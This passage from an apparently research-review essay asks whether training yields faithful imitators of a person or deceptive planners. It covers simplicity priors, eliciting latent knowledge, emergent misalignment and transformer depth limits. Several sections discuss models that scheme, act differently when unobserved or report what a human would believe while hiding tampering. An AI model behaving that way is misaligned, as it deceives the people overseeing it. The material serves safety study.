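A predictor has to account for every train of thought the person might have, while a simulation follows only one. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million reply by running simulations would take millions of runs. Training might therefore favour a reasoner more capable than Ruth, which might not behave as she would in new situations. Wyeth proposes making the person easier to predict by giving the network recordings of brain activity, at first from just before each action and later from further back. If the recordings made the person's next action certain, prediction would be no harder than simulation.

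In an exchange with Wyeth the same year, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that people keep learning for years, while an imitator stops when its training ends. Engineers could add a method for further learning, but then they could no longer rely on the safety of pure imitation. His example was a Pac-Man program trained to copy players who are nice to the ghosts, which would quickly stop being nice if engineers then trained it to raise its score. Wyeth answered that learning is part of what people do, so a better imitator could learn the way they do.

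Byrnes and Wyeth applied this disagreement to a hypothetical example involving AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Engineers would train a transformer on records of AlphaZero improving from a rating of zero to about 2500, which is grandmaster level. Byrnes and Wyeth considered whether the transformer could then continue the improvement to 3500 with its weights fixed. Byrnes felt strongly that it couldn't. Wyeth agreed about present methods but thought a future imitator could do it if it could play about as many games as AlphaZero.

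*You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) develops the objection. An imitator with fixed weights would have to reproduce, in its activations alone, what a learner does by changing its weights over millions of steps. Byrnes imagines training a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it couldn't extend the subject, because the concepts build on one another and each pass through the network has only a fixed number of layers to process them. A commenter replied that the model could write down each insight in a form that its early layers could process quickly next time. Byrnes thought such notes would just be more textbook material. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote.

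Whoever is right about written notes, developers have reason to add other kinds of training if pure imitation limits what a model can do. They already appear to do so. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes leading language models as reinforcement learners held close to an imitator. The case for the safety of imitators therefore applies most directly to the models developers start from, before they add reinforcement learning.

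### When imitation is the wrong answer

As described earlier, engineers who want honest answers may get a model that copies people's mistakes. They may get an imitator of people even when every answer in the training data is correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each plan it considers, and some plans would make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that picture correctly, the network must in some sense represent the tampering. Engineers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the network's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", and train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer.

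At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training. A direct translator converts the information in the network into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ when the video would fool a person. At the order desk, a network might infer from small signs that a parcel is lost. If Ruth would miss those signs, a human simulator would tell the customer that the parcel is on its way.

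A penalty on description length can favour the simulator over the translator when the network is large. The translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the network, but this can take longer to describe as the network grows and its concepts move further from human ones. The simulator needs a whole model of how a person thinks, but the length of that model is fixed. Christiano and colleagues describe a network whose picture of the world is built on molecules, then atoms, then fields, with each layer adding to the work of counting the people in a room. To use invented figures, if the simulator takes 50,000 bits and translation takes 5,000 bits per layer, the simulator is shorter once there are more than ten layers. Christiano and colleagues admit that their example isn't realistic and can't continue for ever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but they expect other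 mismatches to have a similar effect.

One reader objected that engineers would give people AI helpers to improve their understanding, so the person being simulated would become more complex too. The reply was that this may be true up to a point, but there could be a limit to how complex the best understanding people can reach is.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation time. A translator may be able to reuse reasoning that the network has already done, while a simulator has to reason through the situation again as a person would. The penalty helps only if the training questions are hard enough that this extra reasoning takes substantial computation time. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the network's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a human simulator could still earn this reward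 by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among the possible worlds that fit what a person can see.

Hebbar's way of counting makes the problem worse. Christiano and colleagues include the whole model of a person in the simulator's length, but Hebbar would count only the call to a model that the network already has. The shorter length that gives an imitator of Ruth an advantage over a deceptive agent would also give it an advantage over an honest reporter.

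Bengio and colleagues hope that separating claims from facts will help, because a single fact can explain what many people wrote. If five people complain about a late parcel, "the parcel is late" explains all five messages. The researchers also require the predictor to put the reasons behind its answers into words and give each reason a probability. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words.

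## What kind of simplicity training favours

Hebbar, Hubinger, and Cohen and Hutter all compare programs by length. As Hebbar himself allows, though, gradient descent may never reach the shortest one.

### Carlsmith's doubts about the savings

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, complains in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that discussions of deceptive models are often vague about simplicity. Hubinger uses the word to mean the length of the program you would get by rewriting a network's algorithm in a language such as Python. It can also mean the number of parameters the network needs to run the algorithm. Some writers also call a hypothesis simple when they mean only that it was probable beforehand. In that sense simple models are likely by definition, so their simplicity can't be a reason to expect them.

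Carlsmith finds the parameter version most convincing, because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other work, which should improve performance. He then estimates how much a deceptive model could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, so leaving honesty out of the goal saves a millionth of the network's parameters.

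Even that overstates the possible saving, because a deceptive model needs the concept too, as Kirk objected, so the models differ only in how many parameters they need to point to it. If the network has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a quadrillion, it can label each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a deceptive model could save at most 50 parameters on an average label, or one twenty-billionth of the network. Carlsmith also questions whether complicated concepts are harder to point to at all. A network that has concepts of both pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect beauty, might need much the same instruction to pursue either.

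Carlsmith weighs this saving against the extra reasoning that deception requires. If a network can take 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and spends ten of them working out that it should play along, it loses 0.1% of its computation. That is a thousand times the 0.0001% of parameters that it saved by having a simpler goal than honesty. He guesses that the extra reasoning matters more than the simpler goal, but he thinks other factors, such as when engineers stop training, could easily outweigh both.

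Under a simplicity prior, the same 50 bits would give odds of about a quadrillion to one, however large the network is. Carlsmith and Hubinger could therefore agree on the size of the gap and still disagree completely about its effect, because Carlsmith weighs a saving in proportion to the network's capacity, whereas Hubinger assumes that the absolute number of bits matters.

Carlsmith also points out an odd consequence of the strong assumption. If training selects very hard for simple goals and the order of learning doesn't matter, a deceptive model should end up with the simplest long-term goal available, whatever it was trained to do. If that goal happened to be maximising hydrogen, even a network trained only to collect gold coins would end up with it. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. Something like the salience hypothesis could tie the goal more closely to training, but he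 notes that this would also make the intended goal simpler to specify. That applies to a model trained to imitate Ruth, because how she replies is among the most salient things in her records.

### Counting functions and counting weights

Hubinger's counting argument was that only one goal is exactly the intended one, while a deceptive model could have almost any long-term goal. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope use the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. A network that generalises must implement a fairly specific function, but one that only memorises its training data can do anything on new inputs. Far more functions memorise than generalise, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that memorises.

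One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems and generalised to problems it had not seen. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all 992 problems has about 430 million digits. The fraction of these functions that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate.

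Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail to generalise. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a network for doing badly on new data. The network classified its training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. The same kind of network reached 98.5% with ordinary training, and the bad solutions lay close to the good one in the space of possible weights.

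Belrose and Pope criticise the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. Its answers depend on how one divides the outcomes. Any event gets a probability of 50% if the two outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't". They also reject simplicity arguments, partly because a network that memorised its training data could do something very simple on all new inputs, such as always giving the same answer. They put the chance that future AI systems spontaneously become deceptive at perhaps 0.1% or less.

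Hubinger replied that the argument should count settings of the weights instead of functions. Suppose a network's weights hold $N$ bits and a function requires $k$ of them to take particular values. The other $N-k$ bits can be anything, so the share of all settings that implement the function is

$$\frac{2^{N-k}}{2^{N}} = 2^{-k}$$

Storing the 992 sums takes at least $992 \times \log_2 19{,}999$, or about 14,200 bits. If a routine for addition took 1,000 bits, the settings that contain it would outnumber those that contain the stored sums by $2^{13{,}200}$ to 1. Counting settings this way predicts that the network will learn to add, and it also reproduces the simplicity prior. The variety of possible goals still raises the count for deceptive models, because the bits that specify a deceptive model's goal can take many values.

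The reply preserves the logic of the counting argument, but it treats a network's weights like the text of a program. Critics objected that gradient descent searches through the weights of a network with a fixed structure and running time, and that nobody knows enough about those weights to count the settings that produce a deceptive model.

A commenter on the essay later returned to the agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. The reply was that this agent was far too simple to deceive anyone. The experiment is therefore encouraging evidence about models that can't scheme, but weaker evidence about models that can.

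### Measuring the share of random weights

In a small enough network, researchers can check whether the share of settings falls as $2^{-k}$. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each setting produced.

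To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 answers in a row and estimated how well the row could be compressed. They used a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a sequence by finding patterns that repeat. When they drew the weights from a fairly narrow range, the probability of a function $f$ with complexity $K(f)$ fell roughly as

$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

Hebbar assumed this form, with the probability of each function halving per unit of complexity. But the number of functions doubles with each unit, so the two effects cancel. A random network was therefore about as likely to produce a high-complexity function as a low-complexity one.

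If the bias were slightly weaker, with probability falling only as $2^{-0.9K}$, the functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in their networks by drawing the weights from a range eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that together they were more likely than the simple ones.

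Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set. A learner that chose among these at random did no better than chance. The strongly biased network did much better than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. The researchers could also roughly predict the complexity of the learned functions by combining the random-weight probabilities with the fit to the data. So in this system gradient descent behaves much like a random draw from the weight settings that fit the data, which is close to another of Hebbar's assumptions.

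This is the best support for a simplicity prior among these measurements, but it concerns a narrower kind of simplicity than Hebbar's. This kind of compression finds repetition, and a sequence can have a short program even if it has no repetition that a compressor can find. For example, a few lines of code can print a million binary digits of pi, but Lempel-Ziv compression can hardly shorten them. A planner can be similar, because a short search procedure may produce answers with no obvious pattern. The measurement also uses only a network's answers, so it can't distinguish two internal algorithms that give the same answer to every input. A deceptive model and an honest one that always behaved alike would count as the same function.

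The networks were also tiny, and they weren't transformers. Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns in networks that classified small images, but they had to use a different measure of complexity and couldn't repeat the whole calculation. They suggest that much of the recent progress in large models comes from biases that the training procedure adds to those already present in random weights.

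### Short rules that networks fail to find

The bias also depends on the network's design. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) also studied networks with random weights, but they compared many designs. They measured complexity using Lempel-Ziv compression and two other methods. One breaks a function into waves and measures how much of it consists of high frequencies, meaning that the output changes often as the input changes. The other breaks it into polynomials and measures how much of it needs high powers. The three measures agreed closely.

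Networks using ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, nearly always produced simple functions, regardless of the network's depth or the size of its weights. With several other operations in its place, complexity rose sharply with depth and the size of the weights. Adding more units to each layer didn't affect complexity. Mingard and colleagues had used one of these other operations, called tanh, which is why they could weaken the bias towards simple functions. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, but it was practically useless because it didn't generalise.

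Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a transformer, tends to reduce complexity. So do residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. But attention, which combines information from different places in the text, raises complexity because it multiplies internal signals together.

To see the net effect, Teney and colleagues generated text from an untrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each of 1,000 sequences, they drew new random weights, supplied one random token and had the network add 100 more, always choosing the most probable. The sequences were easier to compress than random ones would be. Replacing the network's usual activation function with ReLU made them simpler still, while tanh or sine waves made them more complex. Teney and colleagues suggest that a bias towards simplicity may also explain why language models often repeat themselves.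 The result extends the finding to the design behind language models, but only in a limited way, because a network that gets stuck repeating a phrase scores as very simple on this test, and favouring repetition is very different from favouring the shortest program that predicts a person.

Another experiment by Teney and colleagues shows the difference between a short program and a simple function more directly. The network receives several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and has to say whether their sum, divided by a fixed number $M$, leaves a remainder in the lower half of the possible range. They tried $M = 10$, $M = 7$ and $M = 4$. The program is equally short each time, since only one small number changes, but the function is more complex by their measure when $M$ is smaller, because the answer flips more often as the sum grows.

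The ReLU network learned the rule for $M = 10$. For the other two versions, it fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other operations solved all three versions once the researchers tuned them towards higher frequencies. So a standard network can miss a very short rule and learn one that would take far longer to write down, because the longer rule changes more smoothly. If program length alone determined what the network learned, the three versions would have been about equally easy.

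The same preference can lead a network to learn the wrong rule when two rules fit the training data. Teney and colleagues showed networks pictures of handwritten digits beside a coloured strip, and trained them to give a value that matched both the digit and the colour. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the colour. Those with a moderate bias read the digit most accurately, and those with a weaker bias read it less accurately.

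### Preferences that come from the training data

A trained language model also has to choose among explanations each time it reads a prompt. Its weights don't change when it does this, so its preferences may differ from those of the training that produced it. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which the next symbol depended either on the last symbol alone or on the last three. A three-symbol rule can reproduce anything a one-symbol rule can. A model that always used a three-symbol rule could therefore fit every sequence, but it would make worse predictions from short ones because it would have more to estimate.

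The transformers learned to use the one-symbol rule on sequences from one-symbol processes and the three-symbol rule on the others. Deora and colleagues explain this as Bayesian inference. For a rule that looks back $s$ symbols, in an alphabet of $V$ symbols, the logarithm of the probability of a long sequence of length $T$ is approximately the fit minus a penalty:

$$\text{fit} - \frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T$$

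Suppose the alphabet has three symbols and the sequence is 300 symbols long. The penalty is about 25 bits for a rule that looks back one symbol and 222 bits for a rule that looks back three, a difference of 197 bits. If looking further back improved the predictions by half a bit per symbol, it would save 150 bits over this sequence, so the simpler rule would still score better. The more complex rule would score better after about 420 symbols, because its savings grow in proportion to the sequence's length while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the length.

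This formula measures complexity as the number of probabilities the model has to estimate, multiplied by a term that depends on the length of the text. This is a kind of description length, but it covers only the numbers in a rule, not the program that uses them. A planner with very few adjustable numbers could therefore have a small penalty even if its program is long.

Deora and colleagues found the same preference in other settings. In one, transformers had to predict a number from several inputs, only half of which mattered in the simpler cases. With few enough examples, a rule using half the inputs and a rule using all of them both fitted perfectly, and the transformers' predictions were closer to those of the rule using half. The researchers also gave GPT-4 example strings of five to seven bits, each with an answer. Over 50 prompts per condition, GPT-4 tended to copy the first bit when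 the examples fitted both that rule and a majority vote of three bits, and to follow the majority vote when the examples ruled out copying.

The preference disappeared when Deora and colleagues trained a transformer only on three-symbol sequences. Given a sequence from a one-symbol process, a kind it had never seen in training, it still used the three-symbol rule. Similarly, a transformer trained on one-symbol and three-symbol sequences used the three-symbol rule on sequences where the last four symbols mattered. Transformers evidently learn which explanations to consider, and how likely each is, from the mix of processes in their training data, rather than having a general preference for the simplest explanation of a prompt.

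The Bayesian account also gives a version of the salience hypothesis. Write $\pi(s)$ for the share of training sequences that come from process $s$. After the model has read a sequence $X$, its odds between two processes are

$$\log_2\frac{p(s\mid X)}{p(s'\mid X)} = \log_2\frac{p(X\mid s)}{p(X\mid s')} + \log_2\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')}$$

Doubling the number of training sequences from $s$, while keeping the number from $s'$ the same, would raise the last term by exactly one bit, which is the rate in Hebbar's strong form. However, this result assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor. It also describes how readily the model expects a kind of text, whereas Hebbar's hypothesis is about the length of names inside the network. The main experiments used equal shares of the two processes, so they didn't test the rate.

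### What pretraining makes easy to learn

Ruth's imitator starts from a pretrained network, so experiments on fine-tuning are more relevant to it than experiments on random weights. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none on those questions. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a security class.

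Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice made a model misaligned in general, which is surprising because the training data rewarded only a narrow habit. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes to its behaviour on other subjects. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one for a given size of change to the weights, and random disturbances to the weights damaged it less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted towards the general one.

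Soligo and colleagues measured the size of the change to the weights, which is different from both program length and the number of weights involved. Program length might also have predicted the general solution, since "give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice about medicine and nothing else". The general solution probably needs a smaller change because pretraining has already given the network a concept of a harmful or malicious speaker. Strengthening that concept takes a smaller change than building a speaker who is malicious only about medicine. This explanation fits the weak form of the salience hypothesis.

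Changing the pretraining text provides a more direct test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on text with different amounts of discussion of AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised it. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

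If we treat those scores as probabilities, the odds of a misaligned choice fell by a factor of about eight, or three bits. Under the strong form of the salience hypothesis, an eightfold increase in the relevant text would have that effect on a program that names the concept once. But one would need to double the amount of text several times, holding everything else fixed, to tell one bit per doubling from half a bit or from a curve that levels off. A change in answers also doesn't show whether the name of a concept became shorter. The models may instead have learned to predict that AI systems behave well, and then behaved as they predicted an AI would. None of these experiments establishes the rate, although the last one shows that text about AI can matter a good deal.

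### What this implies for an imitator and a planner

These results weaken Krueger's argument where it otherwise looked strongest, for a network trained from scratch on narrow records. Even if an unlimited planner is the shortest program that fits such records, training may not find it, just as the ReLU network in the remainder task didn't find the short rule available to it. Planning is often like that rule in that a small change to the situation can completely change the right answer. If the last courier collects at 4:59 instead of 5:00, the best way to ship an order may be quite different. A small network trained only on Ruth's records might learn a patchwork of habits that resembles neither a planner nor a model of Ruth.

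Belrose and Pope make a similar argument against expecting deceptive models. A deceptive model must change its behaviour sharply when it detects a subtle sign that it could escape, but networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. Belrose and Pope add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at long chains of reasoning.

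Both arguments are weaker after pretraining, because a pretrained network can represent two messages very differently even when they differ by only one word. Once the network has a strong internal signal for "nobody is checking this", behaviour that depends on the signal may be a simple function of what the network already represents, even if it is a jagged function of the text. Measurements on random weights can't show how often training would link behaviour to that signal.

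Pretraining gives the imitator another advantage, which doesn't depend on estimates of its program's length. In Deora and colleagues' experiments, transformers weighted the processes they had been trained on by how common each was in training and how well it fitted the prompt. A language model's training data contains a vast number of passages by ordinary people and comparatively few by planners without human limits, most of them fictional. If, as an invented example, there were a million passages by people like Ruth for each one by an unlimited planner, frequency alone would give the human explanation a lead of about 20 bits before any training on her replies. This supports the expectation that fine-tuning will bring out some model of a person, though it assumes that fine-tuning selects among explanations in much the same way as prompting does.

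It gives less assurance that the person will be Ruth. Suppose she sometimes tells customers that a late parcel has already left the warehouse, but is otherwise honest. Fine-tuning has to teach the network to limit its dishonesty to this lie, just as Soligo and colleagues had to force their model to confine its bad advice to medicine. The network may instead learn to imitate a generally dishonest clerk if that takes a smaller change to the weights and the records contain few occasions on which such a clerk would act differently from Ruth.

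## How large a transformer must be to copy an agent that plans

Hebbar's count of bits doesn't account for how long a program runs. A transformer must process each token in one pass through its layers, so even a program of a few lines may require a large network if it runs for many steps.

Suppose the warehouse has five shelves, and a log lists every time workers swapped the contents of two shelves. Ruth has to say which shelf a parcel is on after the last swap. A program can remember the parcel's shelf, read the next swap, update the shelf and repeat. The program is the same length for a million swaps as for ten, but it takes one step per swap.

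A network that has to answer in a single pass can't repeat the loop. It could devote one layer to each swap, or store the answer for every possible log. There are ten ways to choose two shelves out of five, so logs of six swaps would require a million stored answers. A better method is to join neighbouring swaps in pairs, then join the results in pairs, until one result remains. Ten rounds of joining are enough for 1,000 swaps. But any stretch of the log amounts to one of the 120 ways to rearrange five shelves, so each join has to handle any two of them, or 14,400 combinations, whereas the loop only ever moves one parcel. The network therefore needs fewer steps than the loop but more parameters.

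Planning is often harder to shorten. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 810,000 sequences of four moves. A search program that looks four moves ahead is barely longer than one that looks three ahead, but a network that compared all the sequences in parallel would need room for 30 times as many.

### What one pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) starts from their earlier proof that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and gates that can count how many of their inputs are on. The number of gates can grow no faster than some power of the input's length.

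The shelf problem is among the hardest in another class, $\mathsf{NC}^1$, in which the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as it does when the network joins swaps in pairs. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits could solve the shelf problem for logs of every length, the two classes would be the same, but most theorists believe they are different.

This limit is less restrictive for a real network than it sounds. If each round of joining took two layers, 80 layers would be enough for a log of about a trillion swaps. Depth matters more for problems with no known shortcut of this kind, such as checking whether a conclusion follows from a long list of if-then rules, where each conclusion may trigger another rule.

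A transformer can get round the limit by writing down intermediate results, often called a chain of thought, and reading them back. For the shelf problem it would write the parcel's current shelf after each swap, so that every pass has only one swap to deal with. Let $n$ be the length of the input, $t(n)$ the number of tokens that the transformer writes before it answers, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ the set of problems it can then solve. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

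$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

The left side means that a transformer that writes $t$ tokens can do the work of $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The right side means that a Turing machine with about $t+\log n$ cells of memory can solve any problem that such a transformer can.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the transformer can solve |
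|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need a memory of about $\log n$ cells |
| About $n$ | At least the shelf problem and everything else that a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| Up to some power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof has the transformer write down which symbol the Turing machine writes at each step and which way it moves along its tape. To read the tape, the transformer must find the last step at which the machine was at its current position. Attention can average the earlier moves, but this gives the position $x$ divided by the number of moves $i$, which changes at every step. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the divisor with layer normalisation, which turns the pair $(x/i,\,1/i)$ into something that depends only on $x$. An attention head can then match equal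 positions. The construction also needs idealised attention and a slightly non-standard form of normalisation, and it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

Later theory supports this. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a 2024 result by Li and others, who showed that a transformer of fixed depth can solve inherently serial problems if it writes out its steps, even when its numbers have limited precision. Without the written steps, these problems would require proportionally many layers.

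An imitator gets this help only if its demonstrator's records contain the steps. The order desk's log contains Ruth's replies but none of the thinking she did before typing them. A network trained only on the log has to do the equivalent of that thinking within its layers, except for any part it can spread over the words of the reply.

### Whether the limits are proved

The result that one pass stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is unconditional, but the claim that particular problems lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ depends on a conjecture. As of August 2026, nobody had proved that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ differs from $\mathsf{NC}^1$, or even ruled out that it contains every problem in $\mathsf{NEXP}$, a class that allows exponential time and nondeterministic guesses. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), which includes a hardness result for transformers, assumes a gap between constant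 and logarithmic depth.

AI systems have since settled several famous conjectures in complexity theory. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in November that $\mathsf{VP}\neq\mathsf{VNP}$, an algebraic analogue of $\mathsf{P}\neq\mathsf{NP}$. Neither result settles whether $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ.

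The two companies also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that a certain logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. In response, Aaronson lowered his confidence in $\mathsf{P}\neq\mathsf{NP}$ from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the November proofs. The depth limits also rest on an unproven assumption, that $\mathsf{TC}^0\neq\mathsf{NC}^1$. If the two classes were equal, circuits with a fixed number of layers could handle shelf logs of any length, although they might have to be impractically wide.

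### A learner rebuilt from layers

Theorems of this kind show what transformers cannot do when inputs grow without limit. To estimate the size needed to copy a particular agent, it helps to construct a transformer that does so. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) does this for several algorithms that learn by trial and error, and proves that supervised imitation can recover them.

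Suppose the order desk must choose a courier on each of $T$ days. On day $t$ there are $A$ offers, and a list of $d$ numbers $a_{t,k}$ describes offer $k$ by its price, its distance and so on. The result $r_t$ is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise, with weights that nobody knows. An algorithm called LinUCB first estimates the weights from the days so far:

$$w_t=\arg\min_w \sum_{j<t}\big(r_j-\langle a_j,w\rangle\big)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

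Here $a_j$ describes the offer chosen on day $j$, and the $\lambda$ term keeps the estimate from becoming extreme when there is little data. LinUCB then scores each offer by its expected result plus a bonus for uncertainty:

$$v_{t,k}=\langle a_{t,k},w_t\rangle+\alpha\sqrt{a_{t,k}^{\top}\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{j<t}a_ja_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}a_{t,k}}$$

The bonus is large for offers unlike those already tried, so the algorithm explores. Lin and colleagues use a soft version, which usually picks the highest-scoring offer but gives the others a small probability.

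All of this takes perhaps a dozen lines of code, because programming languages have ready-made commands for such estimates. A transformer has no such command, so it has to start with a guess at the weights $w$ and improve it in stages by gradient descent. The correction at each stage is a sum over past days of $(\langle a_j,w\rangle-r_j)\,a_j$, plus a term for $\lambda$. Attention suits this because it adds up contributions from earlier tokens, each depending on that token and on the current guess. Each stage therefore takes about one layer, and the network can calculate the bonus in a similar way.

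As the history gets longer, the number of stages that plain gradient descent needs grows roughly in proportion to $T$. Lin and colleagues use accelerated gradient descent, which carries some momentum from one stage to the next and needs only about $\sqrt{T}$ stages.

They also cover Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights, draws one set from it at random, and picks the offer that would be best if that set were correct. Their third algorithm, UCB-VI, handles problems in which each choice affects the next situation. In a world with $S$ possible states and episodes of $H$ steps, it estimates from experience where each action leads, then plans backwards from the end of the episode.

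| Algorithm | Layers | Attention heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | about $\sqrt{T}$ | at most $4A$ |
| Thompson sampling | about $\sqrt{T}$ | about $A\,T^{1/4}$ |
| UCB-VI | $2H+8$ | on the order of $HS^2A$ |

The sizes given with "about" omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only their growth is meaningful. Going from 100 days to 10,000 multiplies the number of layers for LinUCB by about ten, while the program stays almost the same length. These sizes are also upper limits, since a cleverer construction might need less. The guarantee that imitation recovers the algorithm assumes that the class of transformers contains a good enough copy, that training finds the best fit, and that there are enough records to train on.

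The result for Thompson sampling involves a demonstrator who always knows the best action. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, in which a transformer learns to predict that action from a record of interactions. The trainers know the best action, but the record doesn't reveal it, so the transformer's most accurate prediction is to give each action the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence. Choosing actions with these probabilities amounts to Thompson sampling, so a network trained to copy this demonstrator learns to explore.

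Both constructions are relevant to the disagreement between Byrnes and Wyeth over whether a transformer with fixed weights can reproduce a learner. Such a transformer can reproduce LinUCB, because LinUCB learns only a short list of weights, which the network can recompute from the history each time. AlphaZero is much harder to reproduce. It learned from 44 million games, and $\sqrt{44{,}000{,}000}$ is about 6,600. Even if learning chess were as simple as estimating courier weights, a network built this way would need thousands of layers.

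### A chess engine in a single pass

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a transformer could learn the judgements of the chess engine Stockfish without explicit search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each move. They then trained transformers to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, each transformer scored all the legal moves and chose the one with the highest score.

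| Player | Parameters | Elo rating in the researchers' tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 million | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer | 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer | 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | – | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | – | 2935 | 100.0% |

Memorisation can't explain these results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. On the chess site Lichess, the largest transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It had a little help from Stockfish, which chose among the transformer's five best moves when both programs gave all five more than a 99% chance of winning.

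The largest transformer trailed the 50-millisecond engine that had taught it by 412 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, it would score about 9% in a match against that engine. Growing from 9 to 136 million parameters added about 60 points per doubling, and the last doubling added 40. If each further doubling added 40 to 60 points, a transformer would need between 30 billion and 340 billion parameters to match the engine. This is a very rough extrapolation from three models, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the gap.

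Search improved play without adding parameters. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters. Its rating was 1992 when it chose moves using only its estimate of the position. With 400 simulated continuations per move, its rating rose to 2470, which is 171 points above a transformer with ten times as many parameters. Leela Chess Zero, a similar engine, gained 440 points from the same amount of search. The comparison with the transformer is loose, because these engines see the whole game and learned by playing against themselves. But each engine's own gain comes from adding a short, repeated procedure to a network whose weights stay the same.

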